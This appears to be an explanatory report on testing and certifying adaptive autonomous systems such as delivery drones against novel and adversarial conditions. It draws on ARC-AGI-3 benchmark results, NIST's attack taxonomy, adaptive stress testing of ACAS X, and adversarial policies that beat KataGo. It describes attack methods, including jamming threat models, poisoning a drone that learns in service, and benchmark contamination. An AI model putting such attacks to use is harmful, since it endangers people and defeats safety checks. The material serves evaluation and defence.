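Suppose a drone fails on 2 in 10,000 deliveries along open streets and on 40 in 10,000 through narrow alleys, where the wind swirls. During certification it uses alleys for 1 per cent of deliveries, so its overall failure rate is 2.4 in 10,000. In service it learns that alleys save battery power and starts using them for 30 per cent of deliveries. Its failure rate rises to 13.4 in 10,000, more than five times the rate during certification.

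The drone is no worse at any task, so repeating the old tests would show no loss, and its worst-case performance is the same as before. Only how often it meets each condition has changed, and a test set that samples conditions in fixed proportions can't detect that. Other people may change these proportions too, for example if pedestrians learn that automated cars always stop and begin to step out in front of them.

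Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems*, propose that the tests should adapt too. In their approach, called scenario coevolution, a pool of test cases develops in parallel with the system and competes with it. For the drone, the tests might begin with landings on open streets. Once the drone starts to favour alleys, a search program or a human tester adds alleys with stronger and more unusual gusts. The drone trains on those, and the program or tester then looks for conditions it now handles badly.

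Old scenarios have to stay in the pool because, under the definition Gabor and colleagues use, a new version is at least as adaptive as its predecessor only if it meets every goal in every environment where the predecessor did. A drone that learns to fly in alleys but can no longer land in still air doesn't meet this definition.

A certification pass mark loses its meaning when the test keeps changing. If the drone passes 98 per cent of scenarios in March and 96 per cent in June, it may have become worse or the scenarios may have become harder. An authority could keep a fixed core of scenarios for comparison and change the rest. It could also test the March version of the drone on the June scenarios. If that version passes only 91 per cent of them, the drone has improved on the new scenarios, and the fixed core will show whether it has become worse on the old ones.

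## Which test conditions count as novel

A novel condition differs in a stated way from what the system or its designers had met before. For example, a drone mistakes a garden pond for its landing pad. The pond was not on the testers' list of conditions, but photographs of ponds may have been common in the drone's training data. Anyone who calls a test novel therefore has to say who or what it is novel to.

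### Four answers to "novel to whom?"

A test condition can be novel because it is absent from the training data, because it lies outside the declared operational design domain, because the designers did not foresee it, or because the system cannot match it to anything it has learned. A condition that is novel in one of these senses may not be novel in the others.

| Condition | Absent from training data | Outside the domain | Unforeseen by designers | Drone finds no match |
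|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet pad at dusk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wind of 12 m/s, practised in a simulator | No | Yes | No | No |
| Bright window reflected in a pond | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Faded pad, shown in a few training images | No | No | No | Yes |

The pond is the most worrying case because the designers never thought of it and the drone classifies it as a pad with high confidence, while the faded pad only causes a false alarm.

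An assessor needs different evidence to check each answer. The developer's data files show what the drone was trained on, and the hazard analysis shows what the designers foresaw. The declared domain is written down, but the assessor can find out what the drone recognises only by testing it.

The right response also differs, because the drone should complete the delivery inside the domain but notice the problem and land or turn back outside it. An assessor who ignored this difference could fail a drone for sensibly refusing to fly.

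### A formal theory of novelty

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, define novelty separately for the world, for the observations a system receives and for the system itself, which they call the agent. They start with a record *E* of every state of the world that the agent has experienced. This record is external to the agent and doesn't depend on what the agent remembers. A function *D* measures how dissimilar two states are for the task in hand, so two gardens that differ only in their flowers could have a dissimilarity of zero for a landing drone. A new state *w*′ is a world novelty if even its closest match in the record differs from it by more than a threshold *δ*:

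min over *w* in *E* of *D*(*w*, *w*′) > *δ*

A new combination of familiar conditions can be novel. If a drone has carried heavy parcels only in still air and light parcels only in gusts, carrying a heavy parcel in a gust can be novel because no earlier flight closely resembles it. A change in how often familiar conditions occur can also count as novel, such as when a drone moves from open streets to alleys.

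Observation novelty applies the same rule to sensor readings, with its own dissimilarity measure and threshold. Agent novelty depends on the agent's response. An input is novel in this sense if the agent can't match it to any known state or assigns it to a special category for new things.

The most useful cases are those in which the three differ. Boult and colleagues would call clear ice on a pad an imperceptible novelty if the camera image looks the same as usual. A transmission glitch that garbles the picture of a familiar pad is a faux novelty, because the world hasn't changed. The pond is an ignored novelty, because it differs from everything in the record but the drone wrongly matches it to a known state.

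A separate quantity, regret, measures how much the novelty harms the agent's performance. It is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best available action. Boult and colleagues showed why regret is needed using CartPole, a standard simulated task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They measured dissimilarity by how badly an ideal agent for the old world would predict what happens next in the new one. When they changed the strength of the agent's pushes or added a steady sideways force, larger changes produced larger prediction errors. But changing the push strength over a reasonable range did not make the agent any worse at balancing the pole, while adding the sideways force did. Once that force exceeded the agent's own push, no action could keep the pole up.

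A large dissimilarity therefore doesn't necessarily make a test hard. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) points out that theories of this kind leave out the complexity of a novelty's domain, which affects how difficult the novelty is to handle.

For certification, the theory's main weakness is that someone has to choose *D* and *δ*. An applicant who sets a low threshold can present a slightly stronger breeze as a novel test. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) simplifies the mathematics by combining the three spaces into one. The evaluator still has to choose a measure that captures the relevant kind of novelty.

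### Why held-out data is not novel

Developers commonly set aside some of their data at random and test the finished system on it. Suppose they hold out 1,000 of 100,000 landing images. The network has never seen those 1,000 images, but chance alone decided which images were held out. By symmetry, the probability that a particular held-out image differs more from its nearest neighbour than any of the 99,000 training images differs from its own is at most one in 99,001. The probability that even one of the 1,000 is so unusual is therefore at most about 1 per cent.

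Held-out images can show that a network has memorised individual pictures, and they give a fair estimate of its error rate in the same mix of conditions as the training data. They reveal little about conditions missing from the data, such as ponds if nobody photographed one. In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) asks for test conditions that are new relative to training, because a system can succeed within its training distribution and fail just outside it.

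### How SAIL-ON tested novelty

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a programme called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). According to *NovPhy* (2023), a testbed that uses the programme's categories, SAIL-ON defined novelty as a situation that violates an explicit or implicit assumption in the agent's model of the outside world.

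*Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) explains that one group in the programme supplied novelty generators for the test domains and another built the agents. The jobs had to be separate to keep the changes secret, so that nobody wrote the test for their own agent. A working group sorted possible changes into eight levels.

| Level | What changes | Example for a delivery drone |
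|---|---|---|
| 1 | Objects | A new type of landing pad |
| 2 | Agents | A robot lawnmower in the garden |
| 3 | Actions of others | Birds that start following drones |
| 4 | Relations | Pads fixed to balconies instead of the ground |
| 5 | Interactions | A pad that lifts in the draught from the rotors |
| 6 | Environment or rules | Much thinner air |
| 7 | Goals of others | Other drones that want the same pad |
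| 8 | Events | A power cut that darkens the street during a landing |

The programme also graded changes as easy, medium or hard to cope with. Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, mapped possible military surprises onto the programme's categories so that the same techniques could measure an agent's ability to detect a change, characterise it, and accommodate it by continuing to perform.

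One of the test domains was the board game Monopoly. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports trials by an independent evaluator that DARPA funded separately. In each trial, an agent played 100 games against three simple opponents. The evaluator introduced a change during one of the games and kept it for the remaining games. The changes affected the classes of things in the game, their attributes or how the game represented them.

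| Change | Difficulty | Detection accuracy (%) | Games won (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5 |
| Class | Easy | 40.0 | 71.1 |
| Class | Medium | 46.7 | 64.9 |
| Class | Hard | 48.0 | 28.9 |
| Attribute | Easy | 90.3 | 70.5 |
| Attribute | Medium | 90.0 | 94.4 |
| Attribute | Hard | 75.0 | 61.5 |
| Representation | Easy | 52.0 | 75.0 |
| Representation | Medium | 32.0 | 78.1 |
| Representation | Hard | 32.0 | 81.6 |

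Four equally good players would each win 25 per cent of games, so this agent lost almost all of its advantage under the hard class changes. The best competing agent won 43 per cent of games in those trials while detecting half as many of the changes. With hard changes of representation, the first agent detected only about a third of them but won more often than in unchanged games. Detection and performance therefore need separate pass marks.

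The difficulty grades were unreliable for this agent. Its results improved as the changes of representation went from easy to hard, and the medium attribute changes seem to have made the game easier for it. An authority that relied on the label "hard" could give one applicant a much easier test than another.

The table has no detection figure for the unchanged games, where false alarms would be easiest to count. An agent that reported a change in every game would detect every real change, so an assessor needs to know the false alarm rate as well as the detection rate.

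### Measuring recovery

Suppose a drone completes 95 per cent of its landings, falls to 40 per cent when a new type of pad appears, and then recovers to 70 per cent. It has lost 55 percentage points and regained 30. The share of the loss that it has regained is:

*R* = (70 − 40) ÷ (95 − 40) = 30 ÷ 55 ≈ 55%

Testers should report the original figures alongside this measure. A drone whose performance drops from 95 to 93 per cent and stays there has regained nothing, but it is much safer than one whose performance climbs back to 70. The result also depends on how long testers wait before measuring the low point, because a drone that recovers within three landings may appear to have had no drop at all.

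It may also be impossible to get back to 95 per cent, as it was for the CartPole agent facing a strong sideways force. If a drone built for the new pad succeeds only 75 per cent of the time, the first drone, by improving from 40 to 70 per cent, has regained 30 of the 35 points available, or about 86 per cent. An assessor could use the 86 per cent figure to judge how well the drone adapts, but a success rate of 70 per cent may still be too low for flying over gardens.

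### When most alarms are false

Suppose a novelty detector catches 90 per cent of novel episodes and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of ordinary ones. If one episode in 1,000 is novel, 100,000 episodes would divide as follows.

| | Episodes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 100 | 90 |
| Ordinary | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8 per cent, are right. If each alarm makes the drone land, more than nine in ten of those landings are unnecessary. To make half the alarms right, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.09 per cent without missing more of the real changes.

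In a test where half the episodes are novel, about 99 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. An authority therefore has to recalculate this figure using the share of novel episodes expected in service, which nobody knows precisely for unforeseen conditions.

Lasting changes are easier to detect. If the drone waits for three alarms in five deliveries, it will recognise one about 99 per cent of the time. Ordinary conditions will trigger that rule in about one in 100,000 sets of five deliveries, unless something like a week of low sun causes the same error every day. Waiting doesn't help with a single pond, because the drone has only one chance to notice it.

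### How quickly ARC-AGI-3 wore out

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that measures how efficiently AI agents cope with unfamiliar games. Each game is a grid of coloured cells with no instructions or stated goal, so the agent has to work out what its actions do and how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 25 public games for demonstration and 110 private ones. The Foundation uses half of the private games to test commercial models, which carries a small risk of leaks, and keeps the other half under tighter security for its competition.

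The designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also made the private games deliberately unlike the public ones. To check that each game was solvable, they gave it to ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two solved it completely on their first encounter.

The score compares the number of actions the agent takes, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*. For each level of a game, it is:

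*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

An agent that uses twice as many actions as the baseline on a level gets 25 per cent for it, and one that uses ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and limits on each game's score prevent high efficiency on a few levels from making up for unfinished ones.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also scored below 1 per cent. Scores then rose rapidly.

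| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard setup (%) | Adapted setup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

The July figure comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the perfect score on 18 November. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives both of that model's scores and the December result.

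In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves its reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these two features tripled an earlier model's score. An authority certifying a drone should therefore test it with the memory settings it will use in service, because a score from another setup could be 30 points too high or too low.

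Scores on an earlier version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, stayed below 20 per cent for five years, until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 per cent to more than 60 per cent in less than six months. EASA's first proposed AI rules were still not final more than a year after publication, so a regulation that named a particular novel test could be out of date before it took effect.

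The rise may mean that the models became better at working out unfamiliar games, or that their training included so many similar games that the test games were no longer unfamiliar. Hiding the test games prevents a model from memorising them, but it doesn't prevent a developer from generating millions of similar games for training. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colours for the numbers in a puzzle although the prompt had not mentioned colours.

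There is also good evidence that systems learn during the games. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 per cent of levels. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that learned during the test only through its context and its own files, without training any weights on the test games. The entry scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard.

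The software around a model can also be less general than it looks. The Foundation had researchers design such software for three public games, then tested it on games the researchers had not seen. With one version, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The model was the same in both cases, so the designers' strategy probably suited only the first game.

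These results don't carry over directly to drones, because the games pause until the player moves, while a drone has to respond to a gust as it happens. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, describes controllers for single predefined tasks as failing immediately when conditions fall outside their training.

### Separating adaptation from earlier training

Kalaitzidis proposes a way to distinguish what a system learns during a test from what it already knew. Testers would place the system in conditions its earlier training could not have prepared it for and check whether it improves while operating in them. They would also interrupt the feedback the system gets from its actions, which should make it adapt less well if it learns from that feedback. Kalaitzidis would compare the system with others that rely only on earlier training and with others optimised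 directly for the test environment.

Testers could introduce a new type of pad and run two copies of the drone that are identical except that one loses its memory after every delivery. The invented figures below are averages over many runs.

| Drone | Success in first 20 deliveries | Success in deliveries 81 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory intact | 40% | 70% |
| Memory wiped after each delivery | 40% | 44% |

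The first drone improves by 30 percentage points. The second improves by 4, perhaps because the weather became easier, so about 26 points of the first drone's improvement come from what it remembered. If both had succeeded 70 per cent of the time from the start, their training would probably have covered the new pad already. Testers could make the same comparison with a system like Frieder's by deleting the files in which it records a game's rules.

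This matters because an authority also wants to know how the drone will handle conditions the authority hasn't thought of. A drone that landed safely only because its developers happened to include the right images may fail in the next unexpected condition. For a condition the authority has just tested, the difference may not matter much, since the drone lands safely either way.

It is hard to find conditions that training could not have covered. The developer of a small landing network can list every image used to train it, but nobody can easily do this for a model trained on a large part of the internet. Kalaitzidis presents these criteria as candidates that still need empirical checks, and warns that any environment can become a target for training once its tasks and scoring stop changing.

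### Criteria an assessor could write down

An assessor could turn these ideas into a short specification for each novel test:

1. Name the record that makes the condition novel, such as the training data or the hazard analysis, with its version and date.
2. Describe the change, the measure of dissimilarity and the threshold before testing begins.
3. State whether the condition is inside the operational design domain, and whether the system should complete its task or stop safely.
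4. Show that the change matters and that the required response is possible. A copy that can't adapt should do worse, while a skilled remote pilot or a drone prepared for the change should succeed.
5. Start the change at a random time unknown to the applicant, and include runs with no change. Under the zero-failure rule, 2,995 unchanged runs without an alarm would support a false-alarm rate below one in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence.
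6. Set separate pass marks for detection, false alarms, failures during adaptation and performance after recovery.
7. Count each independently chosen change as one test, however many flights follow it.

Under the last rule, testing novelty takes many different changes. A thousand landings on one new type of pad may establish how the drone handles that pad, but they count as only one example of how it handles a surprise. As with gust recovery, claiming that the system copes with at least 95 per cent of such changes requires testing it on 59 of them without a failure. Passing all 55 private games in one half of ARC-AGI-3 would support a slightly weaker claim.

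Such claims also apply only to changes that come from the same source. Fifty-nine surprises devised by one team, for example, sample only what that team can imagine. Boult and colleagues argue that any fixed procedure for generating novelties defines a closed world, because everything it can produce is already implicit in its rules.

### A published standard and a secret test

Novel tests are hard to use fairly in certification, because applicants should know in advance what they must achieve, but a test stops being novel once they know what it contains. If the authority keeps everything secret, applicants can't prepare properly or challenge an unreasonable test, but if it publishes everything, they can train for those exact conditions. The ARC Prize Foundation demonstrated the risk of publishing tests by releasing a program that scores 100 per cent on its public games just by replaying human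 moves.

Driving test authorities deal with this by publishing the skills and faults that count, but not everything the learner will meet on the road. An aviation authority could publish the types of change, their permitted severity, the required responses and the pass marks, and keep only the particular changes secret. Before testing, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the sealed test file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. Afterwards, it could release the file so the applicant could check that nobody had changed the test and that every condition fell within the published rules.

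If two applicants receive different secret tests, the tests also need to be similarly difficult. The grades in the Monopoly trials suggest that expert labels are not enough to ensure this. The authority could fly the same reference drone through both sets of tests and adjust them if the drone's results differed. The authority could also give applicants the full flight records and let an independent panel hear appeals.

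A drone's cameras may record the whole test, so the authority should assume that the applicant will know each change afterwards. The authority can move used tests into the published core and write new ones for the secret part. A manufacturer that updates its drones monthly and faces 59 new changes each time would use up 708 a year. Reducing the secret part to 13 changes would mean writing fewer new ones, but passing all 13 would show only that the drone copes with at least 79 per cent of such changes.

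Applicants will also train for the published types of change. This is partly desirable, since a drone that has practised on many kinds of pad is safer to fly, but it makes the remaining secret changes less surprising. The authority can respond by bringing in test writers with different experience, such as accident investigators, maintenance crews and people who live under the delivery routes. A resident with a garden pond, for example, might have thought of the reflection.

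## Which test conditions count as adversarial

Testers call a condition adversarial when someone has chosen it to make the system fail. For example, a thief who wants a delivery drone's parcel can watch a few deliveries, work out what makes the drone land, and try it in a quiet street. A garden pond can be a hazard too, but it stays where it is whatever the drone does. Testers also use the word for computer searches that look for failures, and sometimes for bad weather, and a failure means something different in each case.

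### An opponent, a search and a storm

A real opponent has a goal and responds to the system. If the manufacturer blocks one trick, the thief can try another.

A search program runs thousands of simulated drone landings, adjusting the wind, the parcel and the timing to bring the drone as close as possible to a crash. Real gusts aren't timed to cause crashes, so engineers still have to ask how likely the resulting combination of conditions is in service.

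It is clearer to call harsh conditions such as heavy rain and stray radio interference "stress" than "adversarial", because no one directs them at the drone. They belong with the other conditions in the operational design domain.

Suppose a certain flicker of light makes a delivery drone misjudge its height, and sunlight through leaves produces that flicker on one delivery in a million. As natural stress, the flicker adds one failure per million deliveries, but an opponent who discovers it could reproduce it with a lamp on every delivery to a street. A failure rate measured over ordinary deliveries therefore can't serve as the pass mark for attacks. The certifying authority has to ask how much an opponent would need to know and spend to cause the failure.

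### What a threat model has to state

A threat model is a statement of what an opponent wants, knows and can do. Without one, nobody can test a requirement such as "resists attack".

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks on predictive AI by stage of learning and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to disrupt the service, to make the system give wrong outputs, or to extract private information. The six capabilities include control over training data, control over inputs during use, and the ability to query the system and see its answers. In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the system, in a black-box attack little or nothing, and in a gray-box attack something in between.

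A pass mark must also specify the opponent's budget and number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a one in 1,000 chance of success, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but an opponent who can make 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An attack that works on one drone may then work on every identical drone in the fleet.

The threat model must also state whether the attacker adapts to the defences. Vassilev and colleagues classify adaptive attacks as white-box attacks, which they justify as a way to test a system against the worst case. They warn that many defences have no proof of security, are adopted because they appear to work in practice, and may fail against new attack techniques.

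The opponent's goal can change what counts as a failure. A delivery drone that lands wherever it loses its signal may be behaving safely in ordinary interference, but the same landing is a failure if a thief jammed the signal to steal the parcel.

NIST's taxonomy separates attacks during training from attacks on a finished system, but a delivery drone that learns in operation never finishes training. Someone who puts a false landing pad in a garden every day could influence what the drone learns without touching the manufacturer's data. Testers would have to repeat such an attack over many deliveries and then check how the drone behaves on later ones.

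### A specification for signal jamming

Jamming drowns out a radio signal with stronger noise. A threat model for jamming needs the same elements as one for an attack on machine learning, even though jamming doesn't depend on any weakness in machine learning and NIST leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity. The figures below are invented, and an authority would need to base its own on measured interference.

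| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| System and use | One frozen software version, delivering parcels of up to 3 kg in a suburb in wind below 10 m/s |
| Opponent's goal | Make the drone land where the opponent can take the parcel |
| Knowledge | The public manual and whatever is visible from the street, but no access to the software |
| Access | One ground transmitter, at least 20 m from the drone, that blocks satellite navigation |
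| Strength | Interference 1,000 times as strong as the satellite signal at 200 m, rising to 100,000 times at 20 m |
| Duration | Up to ten minutes per delivery, starting whenever the opponent chooses |
| Attempts | Three independent teams, each with 200 practice flights in a simulator |
| Adaptation | Each team sees the result of every practice flight, then settles on its best plan |
| Scored flights | 59 per team, with wind, parcel and route drawn at random from ordinary deliveries, and the drone's memory cleared each time |
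| Required response | Detect the loss of position within 5 seconds, then use cameras and motion sensors to reach the customer's pad or a reserve pad |
| Failure | Late detection, landing anywhere else, or coming within 2 m of a person or building |
| Pass mark | No failures in any team's 59 flights |
| Control flights | 59 without jamming, with no unnecessary diversions |
| Separate tests | False position signals and interference with the wireless link |

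The interference is a hundred times stronger at 20 metres than at 200 because radio power falls with the square of distance. To avoid disturbing other people's receivers, testers could feed the interference to the drone by cable or work in a shielded building. Allowing practice flights is reasonable, since a thief might buy the same model and experiment on it.

As with gust recovery, 59 flights without a failure support the claim that the drone succeeds on at least 95 per cent of deliveries, but only against one team's plan. They don't show that it would cope with a fourth team's plan. The pass mark is also fairly strict, because a drone that fails on 1 per cent of jammed flights would pass all 177 only about one time in six.

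### Robustness to small changes in an image

For some attacks, engineers can replace trial and error with a guarantee. Let *f* be a network that classifies images, *x* an image and *δ* a change to it. The network is robust at *x* within a radius *r* if:

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*) for every *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *r*

The size of the change, ‖*δ*‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Trying attacks one by one can't establish this property, because an untried attack might work.

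Randomised smoothing can establish it for a modified version of the network. The engineers make many copies of the image, add random noise to each, and take the network's most common answer. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of *σ*, the most common answer has a probability of at least *p*₁, and every other answer has a probability of at most *p*₂. A standard theorem then guarantees that the most common answer stays the same within the certified radius:

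*R* = (*σ* ÷ 2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)]

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It gives 2.326 for 0.99 and −2.326 for 0.01. With noise of 0.5 and those two probabilities, the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. The engineers can only estimate the probabilities by sampling, but if the network recognises the pad in all 688 noisy copies, they can be 99.9 per cent confident that *p*₁ is at least 0.99.

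A radius of 1.16 allows only small changes to an image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a total change of √3, or about 1.73. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover even one pixel changing that much, let alone a sticker on the pad. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, the permitted change is about 0.003 per value, too faint for a person to see.

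More noise doesn't necessarily increase the radius. If the engineers double the noise to 1 and the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, the radius shrinks to 0.84 because the network can no longer recognise the pad reliably.

### From one image to a whole flight

A certified radius covers the classifier's answer for one image, while a landing depends on hundreds of images and the actions between them. If the drone used only the answers "pad" and "no pad", and every altered image stayed within its certified radius, the flight would not change. But drones also use estimates of position and speed, which can shift slightly even when the answer stays the same.

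Suppose the jammed drone tracks its own movement by comparing successive camera images, and an attack makes each estimate wrong by 2 millimetres in the same direction. That error would be acceptable in a single estimate, but at 20 images a second it adds up to 4.8 metres in two minutes, enough to put the drone in the neighbour's garden. The camera then sees a different scene, so the later images differ from those the engineers used to certify the drone.

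In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri describe how errors in perception can spread through planning and control, and how combining sensors or optimising a route can amplify them. They argue that static benchmarks rarely capture these effects. A certified radius is still useful evidence about the vision network, but testing the flight requires searching over sequences of events.

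### Searching for the most likely failure

In search-based testing, a program uses the results of earlier simulations to choose the next one. The program needs a score for how close each run came to failure, because a pass-or-fail result would be the same for every safe run and wouldn't help it choose.

Adaptive stress testing adds a preference for likely failures. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, model the system's surroundings as an agent that learns to make the system fail. At each step, the agent chooses a disturbance, such as a gust, and receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability as a reward. At the end, it receives a bonus if the system failed, or a penalty equal to the distance by which the failure was missed. The bonus is large enough that the search prioritizes finding a failure, then looks for a more probable route to one.

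Suppose one simulated drone crash requires three independent disturbances, each with a probability of one in 100, and another requires a single disturbance with a probability of one in 1,000. The natural logarithms of these probabilities total −13.8 for the first crash and −6.9 for the second. The search ranks the second crash higher because it is 1,000 times as likely.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search varied how the pilots flew when not following the system's instructions. As *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains, the simulator was too complicated to control in every detail, so the search chose the seeds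 for the simulator's random number generators.

The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. Ordinary random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time. In one case, the system told a pilot to climb, but the aircraft swapped heights during the pilot's five-second delay, so the pilot climbed towards the other aircraft from below. In some three-aircraft cases, conflicting messages led the system to give all three pilots the same instruction, and they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

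The researchers started from dangerous encounters and the search then chose awkward manoeuvres, so the 18 per cent is not a failure rate. In large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X reduced the risk of a near collision by 17 to 54 per cent compared with TCAS, the system it was to replace. The other 82 searches do not prove that those encounters were safe, because the program may have missed a failure.

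The researchers also looked for cases in which one system failed and the other did not, which a comparison of averages would miss. Out of 2,700 starting positions, they found 10 that led to near collisions only with ACAS X and 22 that did so only with TCAS. The aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018. ACAS X still had some collision risk, but less than TCAS.

Simulation matters here partly because flight tests can't safely include the worst encounters. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that cost, schedule and safety limit developmental flights to a few scripted encounters in which the aircraft stay safely apart.

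### How superhuman Go programs lost to weak players

The board game Go provides unusually clear evidence about opponents who adapt. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacks on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers trained an attacking program by playing it repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned to win more than 97 per cent of games, even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to play better than any human. Training the attacker took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

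The attacker was otherwise a poor player and lost to amateurs. Its best-known trick was to lead KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, and then surround the ring. Human experts could use the same strategy to beat several other superhuman programs. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that the attacker still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo's search was increased to ten million visits per move.

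In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already added examples of the attack to its training. The researchers trained another version through nine rounds of attack and defence, and built a third program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The new attackers could query each program's network but not see its weights. The table gives the attackers' results against programs using 65,536 visits.

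| Defence | Games won by an attacker trained against it |
|---|---|
| Examples of the attack in training | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

After the first defence, the original attacker never won against the retrained KataGo. But with further training against that program, the attacker won up to 92 per cent of games, using only 8 per cent as much computing as the defence. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which people can easily learn to counter. Another attacker found an unrelated trick that made KataGo give away two stones for no benefit.

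A newer network, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), reduces the weakness further by combining layers that detect local patterns with layers that compare distant parts of the board. This cut the probability of a successful attack from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent on 24 games published with the original attack. However, a test on old games doesn't measure how the network would fare against an attacker trained to beat it.

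A Go program should have been relatively easy to defend. The rules limit the attacker to legal moves, the program plays far better than any human, and its original weakness was public. A delivery drone has none of these advantages, so a certifying authority shouldn't treat good average performance, or success against an earlier attack, as evidence that the drone can resist an opponent.

### When a test is unfair

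A search can also make a safe system look dangerous. In a simulator, a runner can appear two metres from a drone and reach it a quarter of a second later. A drone that accelerates at 5 metres per second squared would have moved only 16 centimetres by then. The collision should count if the drone could have seen her coming and stayed higher, but if she appeared from nowhere, the result is no use for judging the drone. Assessors therefore need to check whether a better decision at any point in the run, not just in the last second, would have prevented the failure.

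Lee and colleagues found similar problems in their results. They could not tell whether aircraft could ever reach one of the starting positions. Some sudden manoeuvres were even less likely than they appeared in the simulator, because it left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic. Errors can also make a test too easy. In this simulator, the pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay and the sensors had no noise.

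Starting from a real event is one way to keep a search realistic. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) reproduces a recorded drone flight in simulation, then changes it gradually to create harder tests. The robotics company ANYbotics adapted the method for its four-legged robot and now requires new software to pass these tests before release. The tests revealed faults that manual testing had missed.

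Likelihood is a good criterion for weather and chance events, but a condition created by an opponent should be judged by whether someone with the stated access and budget could produce it. The rings of stones that defeated KataGo would probably be very rare in ordinary games, so a search that favored likely positions might have missed them. They were still fair tests, because they required only legal moves and people could reproduce them.

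An assessor could apply these criteria to the drone as follows.

| Condition | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A poster that looks like a landing pad | Include | Anyone could put one in a garden |
| A separate change to every pixel of the camera image | Exclude, unless the opponent has access to the drone's software | Nobody on the street could control each pixel |
| A gust that reverses direction in a hundredth of a second | Exclude | Air doesn't move like that at the scale of a drone |
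| A heavy parcel, a gust and a low battery together | Include if the combination is likelier than an agreed limit | Each can occur by chance |
| Jamming stronger than the specification allows | Exclude from the pass mark | It exceeds the opponent's budget |

The assessor should record each exclusion and the evidence for it, because an applicant has an interest in calling every failed test unrealistic. It also helps to rerun an excluded test with the nearest realistic values. If the drone still crashes when the gust takes a full second to reverse, it has a real weakness even though the original test was unfair. Engineers can study the remaining exclusions without counting them against the drone.

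### A fixed list of attacks

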